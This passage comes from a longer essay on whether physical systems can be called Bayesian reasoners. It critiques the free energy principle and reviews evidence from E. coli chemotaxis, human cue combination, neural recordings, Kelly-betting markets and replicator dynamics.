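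The last step is to assign a belief about the outside to each internal state, which is then said to parametrise that belief. The belief, q_μ(η), is a Gaussian distribution with mean σ(μ) and the variance of the outside given the blanket state. When the internal state equals its expected value, the belief is exactly the posterior p(η | b). For example, suppose the middle weight is at 2 mm and its standard deviation is 1 mm. If the right weight is at 1 mm, the belief assigned to it is that the left weight is at 1 mm, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 mm.

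Variational free energy combines the error in this belief with a measure of how unusual the situation is:

$$F(b, \mu) = D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big] - \ln p(b, \mu)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the posterior. The second is the "surprisal", which is large when the combination of blanket and internal states is rare. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as the surprisal. With the middle weight at 2 mm, F equals 2(μ − 1)² plus a constant, so it is lowest when the right weight is at 1 mm, its expected position.

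The expected internal state therefore minimises free energy. In this example, that follows from how we defined the belief and from the fact that a Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the springs don't have to calculate anything.

### Active inference and goals

Da Costa and colleagues include behaviour by dividing the blanket into sensory states, such as a cell's surface, and active states, such as the filaments that move the cell. Given the sensory states, the expected active and internal states together minimise free energy, which they call active inference. After a disturbance, the system tends to return to its typical states, so, like a thermostat, it looks as if it is controlling something.

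The system's "goal" here is the steady state. A cell that usually has a certain acidity counts as preferring that acidity, and the weights count as preferring to be near their resting places. This resembles Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, which gave the highest score to whatever the robot did. The steady-state version is less empty, because someone can estimate the typical states from past observations and use them to predict what will happen after a new disturbance. But it can't distinguish a state the system is trying to reach from one it just tends to fall into.

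### What "as if" means

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) uses "Bayesian mechanics" for the set of theories about systems that "look as if" they estimate the causes of their sensory states. In the paper, a "belief" is only a probability distribution, not a thought that something is true. The paper also denies that the free energy principle is a metaphysical statement about what things really are. The principle starts from a stipulated definition of a "thing", and scientists can use it to write equations of motion for whatever fits the definition.

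Under the free energy principle, any system that meets the mathematical conditions has beliefs, whether or not attributing them is useful to anyone. This differs from Dennett's intentional stance, where we attribute beliefs because doing so helps us predict behaviour. The principle doesn't imply that a cell goes through the steps of a Bayesian calculation.

### Errors in the original argument

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies several mistakes in Friston's 2013 derivation.

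Friston's paper defined the blanket by direct influences, so that the inside and outside could affect each other only through it. Later papers used the statistical definition given above. Biehl and colleagues constructed small linear systems that meet only the first definition, and others that meet only the second. A system can meet the first but not the second because influences travel round loops over time, so the inside and outside can share traces of the blanket's past that its present state doesn't record. Da Costa and colleagues describe a system with a perfect statistical blanket in which the inside and outside influence each other directly, and more strongly than the blanket influences either.

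The original argument also wrongly inferred that the belief and the posterior were equal. It showed that the divergence between them had zero slope, and concluded that the divergence was at its minimum. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is constant, and that constant need not be zero. Biehl and colleagues gave examples where the divergence is as large as you like. They also found systems for which no belief of the required kind exists.

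Newer versions, including the derivation above, avoid these two problems by using the expected or most likely internal state given the blanket. But that quantity depends only on the blanket, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the internal states themselves encode the belief.

Suppose someone sees only the right weight and uses the synchronisation map to guess that the left weight has moved by the same amount. Their average squared error is 1 mm², compared with 0.75 mm² if they ignore the right weight and always guess that the left one is at its resting place. So the "belief" held by the right weight at a particular moment is a worse guide than no information at all, even though the averages match perfectly.

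Friston and colleagues replied that some of the criticisms were correct but that none undermined the principle. They said it applies only when both blanket conditions hold, which early papers hadn't made explicit. They also argued that the size of the divergence doesn't matter if it is roughly constant, because only its slope affects the motion, but they conceded that nothing guarantees that it is. They agreed that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, and compared this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus.

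That comparison is reasonable for describing typical responses, but it doesn't help much in finding out what a particular bacterium believes now, which is what Wentworth hopes to infer from its physics.

### How many systems meet the conditions

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the assumptions on linear systems with weak connections, where they could calculate everything. Blankets held approximately when the connections were very weak, but exact blankets needed special combinations of parameters. The derivation they examined also requires that certain circulating flows, which drive a system away from equilibrium, don't link the system's different parts. They found that this required an agent and its environment to influence each other almost symmetrically, which living things rarely do.

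Their other main objection applies even when these conditions hold. The principle links free energy to the average rate of change of a system in a given blanket state, but some papers treated this as the rate at which the average state changes, which is a different quantity. For example, trains that shuttle back and forth through a station without stopping have an average velocity of zero at the station, because half are going north and half south. Yet every train is moving, and its direction depends on where it was a minute ago. In the weakly connected systems that met the condition on circulating flows, the average rate was approximately zero while the most likely external state kept changing.

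Neglecting history is also a problem for the sugar-seeking cell. Its tally of past readings carries information about whether the cell is heading up the gradient that the sensor's current state doesn't. If the cell had a Markov blanket, its inside couldn't carry this extra information about the outside. The principle in its basic form therefore applies to the weights on springs but not to the cell that accumulates evidence.

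Sakthivadivel (2022), defending the principle in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the derivations by Aguilera and colleagues are largely correct and that the state-based version is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. Friston and others published work on such a version in 2023, and *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (2024) is a commentary on that work. Using paths could solve the problem with the tally, because the tally adds nothing once we know the sensor's entire history.

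The other response is to relax the definition of a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It cites a result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain dimensions, provided that we allow "soft blankets" that leak a little. A "blanket index" measures the leakage and is zero for a strict blanket. Allowing soft blankets makes the principle apply more widely, but we then learn little about a large system from the fact that it has a blanket, because nearly all large systems do.

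### Boundaries and pendulums

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a modelling device as a real boundary. A statistician can find a Markov blanket in a table of probabilities without discovering anything like a membrane. The example from Da Costa and colleagues supports this objection, because its blanket separates two things that push each other directly.

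Some critics make the related charge that defenders confuse the map with the territory, mistaking a feature of their own model for a feature of the system. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply that the two levels are distinct. The scientist has a model of the whole system, and within it some states track the statistics of others. They describe the principle as a map of the part of the territory that behaves like a map. This answers the charge of simple confusion, but it leaves open how much a thing has to do to count as behaving like a map.

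A system seems to need very little to count as performing inference in this sense. Three pendulums hanging in a row with springs between them qualify, as long as their swings are small. The middle pendulum is a Markov blanket between the outer two, and the expected position of each outer pendulum can be predicted from that of the other. If these pendulums perform inference, we learn nothing interesting about a brain by calling it Bayesian in the same sense.

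Defenders mostly accept that such cases qualify. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston write that anything coupled to another thing has a model of it in a "very trivial sense", and suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". Sakthivadivel says that even simple structures at equilibrium have all the ingredients of the principle, and he hopes to learn about complex systems by starting with these easier ones. This is a sensible research strategy, but it means no longer using the principle to identify reasoners.

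### What the principle would establish

The consistency condition of Virgo and colleagues also assigns beliefs to physical states, but it doesn't require a steady state or beliefs that match the true environment, so it allows for a reasoner with a mistaken model. Under the free energy principle, the model is the system's actual steady-state distribution, so in the exact Gaussian case the expected internal state always encodes the correct posterior. This leaves the theorist much less freedom to choose an interpretation. It also means that a bacterium in an unfamiliar pool can't have a false model of that pool once it has settled into a steady state there. But noise is less of a problem, because the match only has to hold on average.

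If we grant all the assumptions, the principle establishes that a thing's average internal state, given the state of its boundary, corresponds to the average state of its surroundings. This can be useful to know about a particular system, and it can be tested. Da Costa and colleagues suggest recording an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the boundary between them, then checking whether the blanket and the synchronisation map exist. A positive result would show that the internal states and surroundings are correlated in a specific way, but not that the organism weighs evidence. The weights on springs would give the same result, and the laws of springs and heat already explain how they move.

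Da Costa and colleagues suggest that cognitive systems may differ from simpler ones in how much structure their models have. A brain's steady state might involve many nested causes, for example, while the weights involve only one. They also propose extending the theory to systems that infer how external states change over time. Either feature might separate a brain from a pendulum, but researchers would have to say how much structure is enough and show that the brain uses it.

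## Evidence from bacteria and brains

The free energy principle applies to weights on springs as well as to brains, so evidence that a system is Bayesian has to come from testing narrower claims about it. *E. coli* is a good test case because researchers can measure what the cell senses, what happens inside it and how it swims. Brains are much harder to study in this way, but psychologists have tested many claims about how people weigh evidence.

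### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight for about a second, and tumbles, in which it turns in a random new direction. It can't steer towards food, but it tumbles later than usual when the concentration of food is rising, so it gradually drifts up the gradient. This is called chemotaxis. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that the cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably before random jostling turns it round. It has to compare concentrations over time instead, which requires memory.

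The cell stores this memory chemically. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme called CheA, and the cell tumbles more when CheA is more active. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA's activity falls within a fraction of a second. Over roughly the next ten seconds, the cell attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which brings the activity back to its usual level even if the concentration stays high. The number of methyl groups therefore records the concentration in the recent past, though this record fades, unlike the tally in the sugar example. CheA's activity reflects how far the present concentration differs from the recent one.

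### How much the cell learns

Berg and Purcell (1977), in *Physics of chemoreception*, asked how accurately anything of this size could measure a concentration. Molecules reach the cell by diffusion, so the number that arrive in a given time varies by chance. The smallest possible fractional error is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta c}{c} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{T\,c\,a\,D}}$$

where T is the measuring time, c is the concentration, a is the cell's radius and D is the rate at which the molecules diffuse. For a typical small molecule at a concentration of one micromole per litre, the error after one second is about 0.14%. If the concentration rises by 1% every tenth of a millimetre, a cell swimming straight up the gradient at 15 micrometres per second experiences a rise of 0.15% in that second. Even an ideal cell could only just detect this within a single run.

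Berg and Purcell used earlier experiments to estimate how long an ideal sensor would need to detect the shallowest gradients that real cells respond to. They got about a second, roughly the length of a run. They concluded that the machinery of chemotaxis "appears to be nearly optimum" and that essentially every molecule a receptor captures contributes to the signal. But their calculation shows only that an ideal cell would have enough time, not how much of the available information a real cell uses.

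Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured this more directly. They tracked swimming cells to find how the concentration changes along a typical path. They fixed other cells in place, changed the concentration around them in small steps, and used fluorescent labels to follow CheA's activity. They measured the response in 442 cells and the random fluctuations at a constant concentration in 262 cells. From these data they calculated how much information CheA's activity carries about the rate at which the concentration is changing.

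In a gradient where the concentration rises by about 2% every tenth of a millimetre, the cell gets roughly 0.01 bits per second. A signal that raises the probability of "up" from 50% to 56% carries about 0.01 bits, so the cell controls its tumbling using very weak evidence.

However, the cell uses this evidence well. Mattingly and colleagues derived the highest speed at which a run-and-tumble swimmer with a given information rate could climb a gradient, and found that the cells climbed at about 66% of that speed. No real cell could reach 100%, because the best strategy requires knowing the current rate of change immediately, and a cell needs time to estimate it.

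Their later work compares the cell with an ideal sensor that uses every molecule that arrives. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) report in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* that CheA's activity in very shallow gradients carries at most about 1.4% of the information available to the ideal sensor. In the steepest gradient they considered, it carries about 10%, mainly because an ideal sensor has less of an advantage over a poor one when the signal is strong. *Nature Physics* published a version of this work in January 2026 under the title *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

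The same cell is therefore about 66% efficient when judged by how well it acts on the information it has, and about 1% efficient when judged by how much of the available information it obtains. The 1% figure overstates how much climbing speed the cell loses, because maximum speed grows only with the square root of the information rate. Endres notes that in simulations, an ideal cell with access to all the information climbed only a few times faster than a realistic one.

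The choice of ideal also affected a claim about a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*. An earlier study put it within a factor of about 6 of the physical limit, assuming that the cell makes a fresh estimate every 0.1 seconds. Mattingly and colleagues point out that an ideal cell could average over about 0.45 seconds, which is how long its direction stays informative. The precision of the estimate grows with the cube of the averaging time, so the correction puts the bacterium about 90 times further from the limit.

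Most of the information loss in *E. coli* seems to occur early. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System and Its Application* (2025) treats two motors on the same cell as duplicate readouts of its internal signal. The results suggest that the motors don't significantly limit the flow of information in weak gradients. Mattingly and colleagues list several possible reasons for the noise further upstream. The cell has to work across a huge range of concentrations, a better sensor might use too much energy, and the cell may need to do other things, such as stay near a peak once it has found one.

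This last possibility raises the question of what the cell's utility is. All the figures above assume that it should climb as fast as possible. Endres cites work by Celani and Vergassola, who argue that the cell instead maximises its minimum food intake across all the concentration patterns it might meet. Others think some of the noise is useful because it produces occasional very long runs, which help the cell explore when food is patchy. A cell that climbs much more slowly than it could might still be close to optimal for one of these goals. Biologists would need separate evidence to choose the goal, such as measurements of which behaviour increases growth in realistic surroundings.

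These experiments support a claim about behaviour, that *E. coli* climbs gradients at a good speed given what it senses. They don't show that anything in the cell represents a probability. Information in this sense is only a statistical relation between CheA's activity and the outside world, and a reflex can carry such information too.

### A Bayesian reading of the receptors

Chemical reactions can in principle carry out Bayesian calculations. Kobayashi (2010), in *Implementation of dynamic Bayesian decision making by intracellular kinetics*, showed mathematically that a reaction network with two positive feedback loops can keep updating a decision about a changing environment. But cells may not use such mechanisms. Kobayashi and Kamimura (2013), in *Bayesian Information Processing in Stochastic Intracellular Systems*, describe the general idea as "not yet proven". *Embodying probabilistic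 inference in biochemical circuits* (2018) points out that only some of the reaction networks that can encode such calculations are plausible inside a cell.

Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, started instead from the standard model of *E. coli*'s receptors. They imagined a cell that swims either up or down a gradient, changes direction at random, and gets noisy readings of the concentration. A Bayesian in this position would update Z, the probability that it is heading down, by the equation

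$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = -R\,(Z - \bar p) + K\,Z(1-Z)\,\frac{dY}{dt}$$

The first term moves the belief back towards the prior p̄, because the cell may have turned since the last evidence arrived. The ideal value of R depends on how often the cell changes direction. The second term adds new evidence from the noisy signal Y, which falls as the food concentration rises. K measures how strongly the signal counts as evidence.

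If we ignore the noise, this equation has the same form as the receptor model. Receptor activity corresponds to Z, so a cell that is "confident" it is heading down tumbles more. The methyl groups correspond to the part of the calculation that carries information from the past. In this mapping, the cell's beliefs are about its direction of travel, which is the hidden variable, and the posterior is the fraction of receptors that are active.

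The theory also predicts how quickly methylation changes at each level of activity. Nakamura and Kobayashi compared the predicted curve with published measurements and found a close match after adjusting two numbers. The curve slopes gently in the middle and drops steeply near full activity. This shape is distinctive, so the match is some evidence for the theory, though the two adjusted numbers are less encouraging.

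One is the prior, which is 0.28 for "down". Nakamura and Kobayashi interpret this as an expectation that the cell is probably swimming up. In their one-dimensional model, a cell that headed down 28% of the time would climb at 44% of its swimming speed. The cells in the 2021 experiments climbed at less than a tenth of their swimming speed, so this prior would give "up" much too high a probability in those gradients, though it might suit steeper ones.

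The other number gives R, which is about 0.034 per second, so old evidence fades over about 30 seconds. Given how often real cells change direction, the ideal rate is about 0.3 to 1 per second, so evidence should fade over about 1 to 3 seconds. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may turn less often in the wild than in laboratory liquids. They also mention that one constant in their estimate may be 15 to 20 instead of 6, but that would only raise R to about 0.1. Finally, they suggest that evolution has optimised the network's structure but not its exact settings.

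Even a perfect match wouldn't fully determine the cell's world-model. The ideal K depends on the ratio of gradient steepness to noise, so we could read the same cell as expecting steep gradients and a poor sensor, or shallow gradients and a good sensor. The heads-minus-tails counter has the same ambiguity.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than the tests of swimming speed, because the variables in the equations correspond to real molecules. But an engineer could describe the same molecules as a feedback loop that keeps CheA's activity steady. Biologists could test the Bayesian description by comparing strains or species that turn at different rates. If the cells that turn more often also forget faster, as the filter requires, the feedback description alone would not explain why.

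### Combining sight and touch

The best-known evidence that brains are Bayesian comes from experiments in which people have two sources of information about the same thing. Suppose that your estimate of an object's height has a variance of 1 when you look at it and 4 when you touch it, and that the errors are independent and follow bell curves. With no prior preference for any height, a Bayesian weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

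$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{1/1}{1/1 + 1/4} = 0.8, \qquad w_{\text{touch}} = 0.2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/1 + 1/4} = 0.8$$

If the object looks 55 mm tall and feels 60 mm tall, the best estimate is 56 mm. Its variance of 0.8 is lower than that of either sense alone.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both together, and added different amounts of noise to the visual display. People's measured precision with each sense alone closely predicted their judgements with both. They relied mostly on sight when the display was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy, and their judgements with both senses were about as precise as optimal combination allows.

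The precision rules out a simpler explanation, that a person uses only sight 80% of the time and only touch 20% of the time. That would give the same answer on average as the Bayesian, but with a variance of at least 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice the Bayesian's. The single-sense measurements also fixed the predictions in advance, which left little room for adjusting the theory afterwards. However, the experiment tested only how people weight evidence, not whether they have sensible priors, and it doesn't show how the brain arrives at the weights.

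### Suboptimal decisions and adjustable priors

*Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) lists many other experiments in which people fall short of the ideal. For example, when one answer is correct more often than the other, people typically don't shift their judgements towards it enough. They also misjudge how confident they should be, and often trade speed against accuracy badly. Rahnev and Denison think researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build models that specify the evidence, prior, cost function and decision rule people actually use.

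A defender of the Bayesian view can often explain an apparent mistake by changing the prior. In the size-weight illusion, people lift two objects of equal weight and feel that the smaller one is heavier. This seems anti-Bayesian, because we expect larger objects to be heavier and a prior should pull perception towards what we expect. But Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The size-weight illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, gave a Bayesian account in which people also infer the objects' densities and expect smaller objects to be denser.

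In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) object to this kind of flexibility. They argue that theorists choose priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data, and that non-Bayesian models often explain the same results equally well. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, make a related criticism of models that explain behaviour entirely by its rationality and ignore how the brain works. They compare these models to behaviourism, which also tried to do psychology without studying mental processes.

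In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian models are mostly a way to investigate what people assume and how they learn, rather than a claim that people are optimal. On this view, each specific model is meant to be falsifiable, but the general framework isn't. In *The Imaginary Fundamentalists*, Chater and colleagues (2011) replied to Jones and Love that Bayesian researchers do care about mechanisms.

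I think the replies defend Bayesian modelling well, but they give up much of what Wentworth needs. If a Bayesian model is only a useful language for describing people's assumptions, its success doesn't show that brains approximate an independent ideal.

The objection about priors is much weaker when someone measures the prior separately. People's judgements of tilted patterns are biased towards horizontal and vertical. In *Cardinal Rules*, Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011) worked out which prior would produce these biases and found that it closely matched how often different orientations occur in photographs.

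### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) offer another explanation for mistakes in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. They propose that the mind uses the strategy that best balances the quality of its decisions against the time and effort needed to make them. This applies bounded optimality to psychology, and it predicts that people will make some errors because avoiding them would take more time and effort than the better decision would justify.

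Suppose that the evidence makes "left" 70% likely, and a correct answer earns one point. An exact Bayesian always answers "left" and is right 70% of the time. A method that needs less computation is to imagine one answer, with a 70% chance that it is "left", and give that answer. This is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Imagining three answers and following the majority raises this to 61%. If each imagined answer reduces the score by 0.02 points, imagining only one gives the highest average score. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar argument, showing that a few such samples are often enough for a good decision.

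If the theorist can choose the cost freely, they can make this example fit almost any success rate from 50% to 70%. The cost then plays the same role as Shah's utility function, which fits whatever the system does. But once the theorist fixes the cost at 0.02 points, the theory predicts that if the prize rises to ten points, people will imagine fifteen answers and succeed 68% of the time. If people don't improve when the prize rises, this version of the theory is wrong.

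The account therefore remains falsifiable when costs are added, provided that the same costs have to explain behaviour across different prizes, time limits or tasks. An analysis that adds a new cost for each new mistake could be made to fit any behaviour.

### Uncertainty in neural activity

Recordings from neurons can help test claims about mechanism. There are two main ideas about how neurons might represent uncertainty. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) propose that the activity of many neurons represents a whole probability distribution at once. With a realistic kind of neural noise, the brain could then combine sight and touch by adding the activity of two groups of neurons. In sampling theories, the activity at each moment instead represents one possible state of the world, so greater uncertainty appears as greater variation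 over time.

In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020) tested whether such uncertainty affects decisions. They recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that were classifying the orientation of patterns, and used the activity in each trial to estimate both the most likely orientation and how uncertain it was. The uncertainty helped to predict the monkeys' choices, even among trials where the patterns had the same contrast. This is important because neural activity often contains information that an experimenter can extract but the animal never uses.

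More recent work has looked for priors across the whole brain. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) trained mice to report whether a pattern appeared on the left or the right. The probability of "left" switched between 0.2 and 0.8 without warning. The mice learned to expect the more frequent side, and the researchers could decode this expectation from at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, including early visual areas.

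But the mice didn't seem to calculate the expectation as an ideal Bayesian would. A running average of their own recent choices explained their behaviour better. A mouse following such an average leans further towards "left" after wrongly choosing it, even though the missing reward has shown that the pattern was on the right. So the brain may contain something that works as a prior without updating it by Bayes' rule. Calling the mice approximately Bayesian therefore describes their performance on this task fairly well, but it poorly describes how they learn.

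### The single neuron again

Richard Ngo gave a single neuron as an example of something that isn't even approximately Bayesian. Some neuroscientists think neurons are more sophisticated than this suggests. In the Brain Inspired episode *BI 205 Dmitri Chklovskii*, for instance, Chklovskii describes each neuron as a controller that predicts its inputs. Whether Ngo is right depends on details that any such claim has to specify.

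*Bayesian Spiking Neurons I* (Denève, 2008) models a neuron whose inputs are evidence about a hidden cause, such as an edge in part of the visual field, that occasionally appears or disappears. The neuron's internal state represents the log odds that the cause is present. In the model, a neuron that tracks these odds behaves much like the standard textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs while their effects slowly fade.

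This leads to the testable prediction that inputs providing stronger evidence should have stronger connections to the neuron, just as the seismologist's scores give more weight to earthquake sensors that provide stronger evidence. If a spike from input A multiplies the odds of an edge by 4 and a spike from input B multiplies them by 2, the connection from A should be twice as strong as the one from B.

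A neuron with equally strong connections would add up its inputs and fire at a threshold, but it would be a poor Bayesian about this edge. Ngo is right that adding up signals isn't enough, but his general denial is too strong, because a particular neuron could have the right connection strengths for a particular cause. An experimenter could test this by making input A less reliable and checking whether its connection weakens by the predicted amount. If it doesn't, the neuron is at best Bayesian for the conditions it started in, and the simple threshold rule predicts its behaviour just as well.

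## Markets and populations as reasoners

One idealised kind of betting market follows Bayes' rule exactly, even though its traders never change their beliefs. For cells and neurons, the evidence shows at most that they follow it approximately.

### Kelly betting

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a market in shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Each trader i gives the event a probability pᵢ and uses Kelly betting, choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. If pᵢ is above the share price p_m, the trader stakes a fraction (pᵢ − p_m)/(1 − p_m) of their wealth on the event. If pᵢ is below p_m, they stake a fraction (p_m − pᵢ)/p_m against it.

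Let wᵢ be the trader's share of all the money in the market. The bets for and against balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities, p_m = Σ wᵢpᵢ. If the event happens, each dollar staked on it earns a profit of (1 − p_m)/p_m. Multiplying this by the stake gives the total profit, so a trader who backed the event now has

$$w_i + \frac{w_i\,(p_i - p_m)}{p_m} = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{p_m}$$

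A trader who bet against the event loses their stake, which also leaves them with pᵢwᵢ/p_m. This is Bayes' rule, with wᵢ as the prior probability that trader i has the right forecast, pᵢ as the likelihood, and the price p_m as the overall probability of the evidence.

For example, suppose two bettors have $50 each and assign an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 0.6. The first stakes half their money on the event and the second stakes a third of theirs against it. If the event happens, they have $66.67 and $33.33. Their wealth shares are now 2/3 and 1/3, and the next price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67. If the event does not happen in the next round, the shares become 0.4 and 0.6 and the price falls to 0.56.

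The first bettor's probability stays at 0.8 and the second's at 0.4, so the posterior exists only in how the money is divided between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders with random fixed beliefs. After 15 rounds, in ten of which the event happened, the distribution of wealth closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who began by treating every frequency as equally likely.

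Even if no trader is right, the market's total logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts, never exceeds trader i's by more than ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's loss never exceeds the best trader's by more than about 4.6, however many rounds they play. The same guarantee holds for a Bayesian without realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true.

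Many gamblers stake only part of the Kelly amount, out of caution. If both bettors in the example staked a fifth of it, the first would have 53% of the money after one round instead of 67%, and the next price would be 0.61. In simulations of 100 such traders, recent events affected the price more than old ones, even though the true frequency never changed.

### Natural selection

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Cosma Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently pointed out that a standard model of natural selection has the same form. If xᵢ is the share of type i in a population, fᵢ is its fitness (its average number of descendants) and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, then its share in the next generation is

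$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, f_i}{\bar f}$$

Suppose two strains of bacteria are equally common, and members of the first leave 1.6 descendants on average while members of the second leave 0.8. The population mean is 1.2, so the strains' shares become 2/3 and 1/3, as the bettors' did.

| Bayes' rule | Kelly market | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Trader i has the right forecast | Type i |
| Prior | Share of wealth | Share of population |
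| Likelihood | Trader's probability for what happened | Fitness |
| Probability of the evidence | Price | Mean fitness |

The third column is the weakest match, because fitness needn't behave like a probability. A hypothesis's probabilities for all the possible observations add up to 1, so one hypothesis can't give every observation a higher probability than another does. But one strain can leave more descendants than another in both wet years and dry years. To treat fitness as a likelihood, a theorist would have to invent a third kind of year, in which the fitter strain does worse, and assume that it never occurs.

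Fitness can also depend on how common a type is. Suppose two strains eat different sugars, so that whichever is rarer has more food. They may settle at half the population each. To behave this way, a Bayesian would need evidence whose likelihood depended on their current opinion, which ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow. Shalizi therefore describes Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator equation. Harper finds one similarity that holds even when fitness depends on how common a type is. In the continuous-time version, a population near a stable mixture of types keeps getting closer to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, this mixture is where selection leads, and needn't be a fact about the outside world.

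Mutation is a less serious problem. If a tenth of each strain's offspring turn into the other strain, the shares in the example become 63% and 37% instead of 67% and 33%. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that this matches how a Bayesian would update if they thought the true hypothesis may change between observations. Such a reasoner usually forgets old evidence quickly, so Akyıldız compares evolution to tracking a moving target rather than to learning. As with the forgetting in *E. coli*, the match is useful only if the mutation rate suits how fast the environment changes.

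Iacovacci (2026) argues in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the analogy fails once mutations occur, because the equation is no longer a single application of Bayes' rule. The disagreement is partly about which ideal to use. Both versions of the equation assume an infinite population, but in a group of ten cells, a type can die out by chance, which isn't evidence of anything.

### Whether the shared equation is enough

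Iacovacci also notes that any system of proportional growth follows the replicator equation when we measure it in shares. If you put $100 in an account that pays 5% and $100 in another that pays 2%, the first account's share of your savings grows exactly as a posterior would, but that doesn't make the bank a Bayesian reasoner.

The Kelly market has a stronger claim, because its traders assign probabilities to real events and the updated wealth shares determine the next forecast. But some of its Bayesian character follows from the arithmetic of betting. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth on an event at a price of 0.6 makes the same bet as a Kelly bettor whose belief is 0.7, even if they chose the stake on a whim. We can work out such a belief for every bet, so if the bets balance and nobody adds or withdraws money, wealth always changes according to Bayes' rule for some set of beliefs,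 much as Shah's construction makes every robot a utility maximiser.

The claim has no content unless an economist measures the traders' beliefs separately or shows that traders who did well in the past continue to forecast well. Otherwise, the market is only giving more influence to traders who were lucky.

The market also doesn't require its traders to reason in order to be Bayesian. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) draws the same distinction in evolutionary theory, between models in which players update their beliefs about an opponent and models in which the population equation itself is the update.

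### Markets without a single utility function

The standard theory pairs Bayesian beliefs with one utility function. A group of Kelly bettors fits this theory unusually well. At any price, their combined demand for shares equals that of a single Kelly bettor who owns all their money and holds their wealth-weighted average belief. Economists call a single agent that stands in for a whole group a representative agent.

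A single utility function that describes a group's choices is much harder to find when people want different things. Suppose Ann spends 80% of her money on apples and 20% on bread, while Ben does the reverse. If they are equally rich, half of their joint spending goes on apples. If Ben has three-quarters of the money, the share falls to 35%. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so someone who ignores the distribution of wealth would think that the pair's tastes had changed.

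According to *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024), a representative agent that doesn't depend on the distribution of income exists only in very special cases, such as when everyone has the same tastes and splits their spending in the same proportions at every income. Households that redistribute money among their members to maximise a shared measure of welfare also behave like one agent, but Ann and Ben meet neither condition.

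Whether a group has a representative agent also depends on the definition. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the agent's preferences to match a weighted average of the members' utilities. Such an agent exists only if each person's utility is linear in what they receive, which excludes even the logarithmic utility of Kelly bettors. *Lecture 0*, from an Oxford economics course, uses a weaker definition, under which a representative agent exists if markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every risk. But the distribution of wealth can still affect outcomes, and the lecture calls complete markets unrealistic.

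Even a representative agent that predicts purchases perfectly may be a bad guide to what people want. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) cites a result by Dow and da Costa Werlang that such an agent can prefer situations in which every member of the group is worse off.

### Committees with vetoes

After trying to find the utility function of financial markets, Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that a market can be impossible to exploit without having one, because the distribution of wealth is a hidden internal state. The traders won't give their money to each other, so the market has no preference between two distributions and stays with the one it has, which means its preferences are incomplete.

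He compared such a system to a committee that needs unanimous agreement to change anything. An example from his later work has two members, John and David, who share a pizza. Their utilities for three toppings are:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

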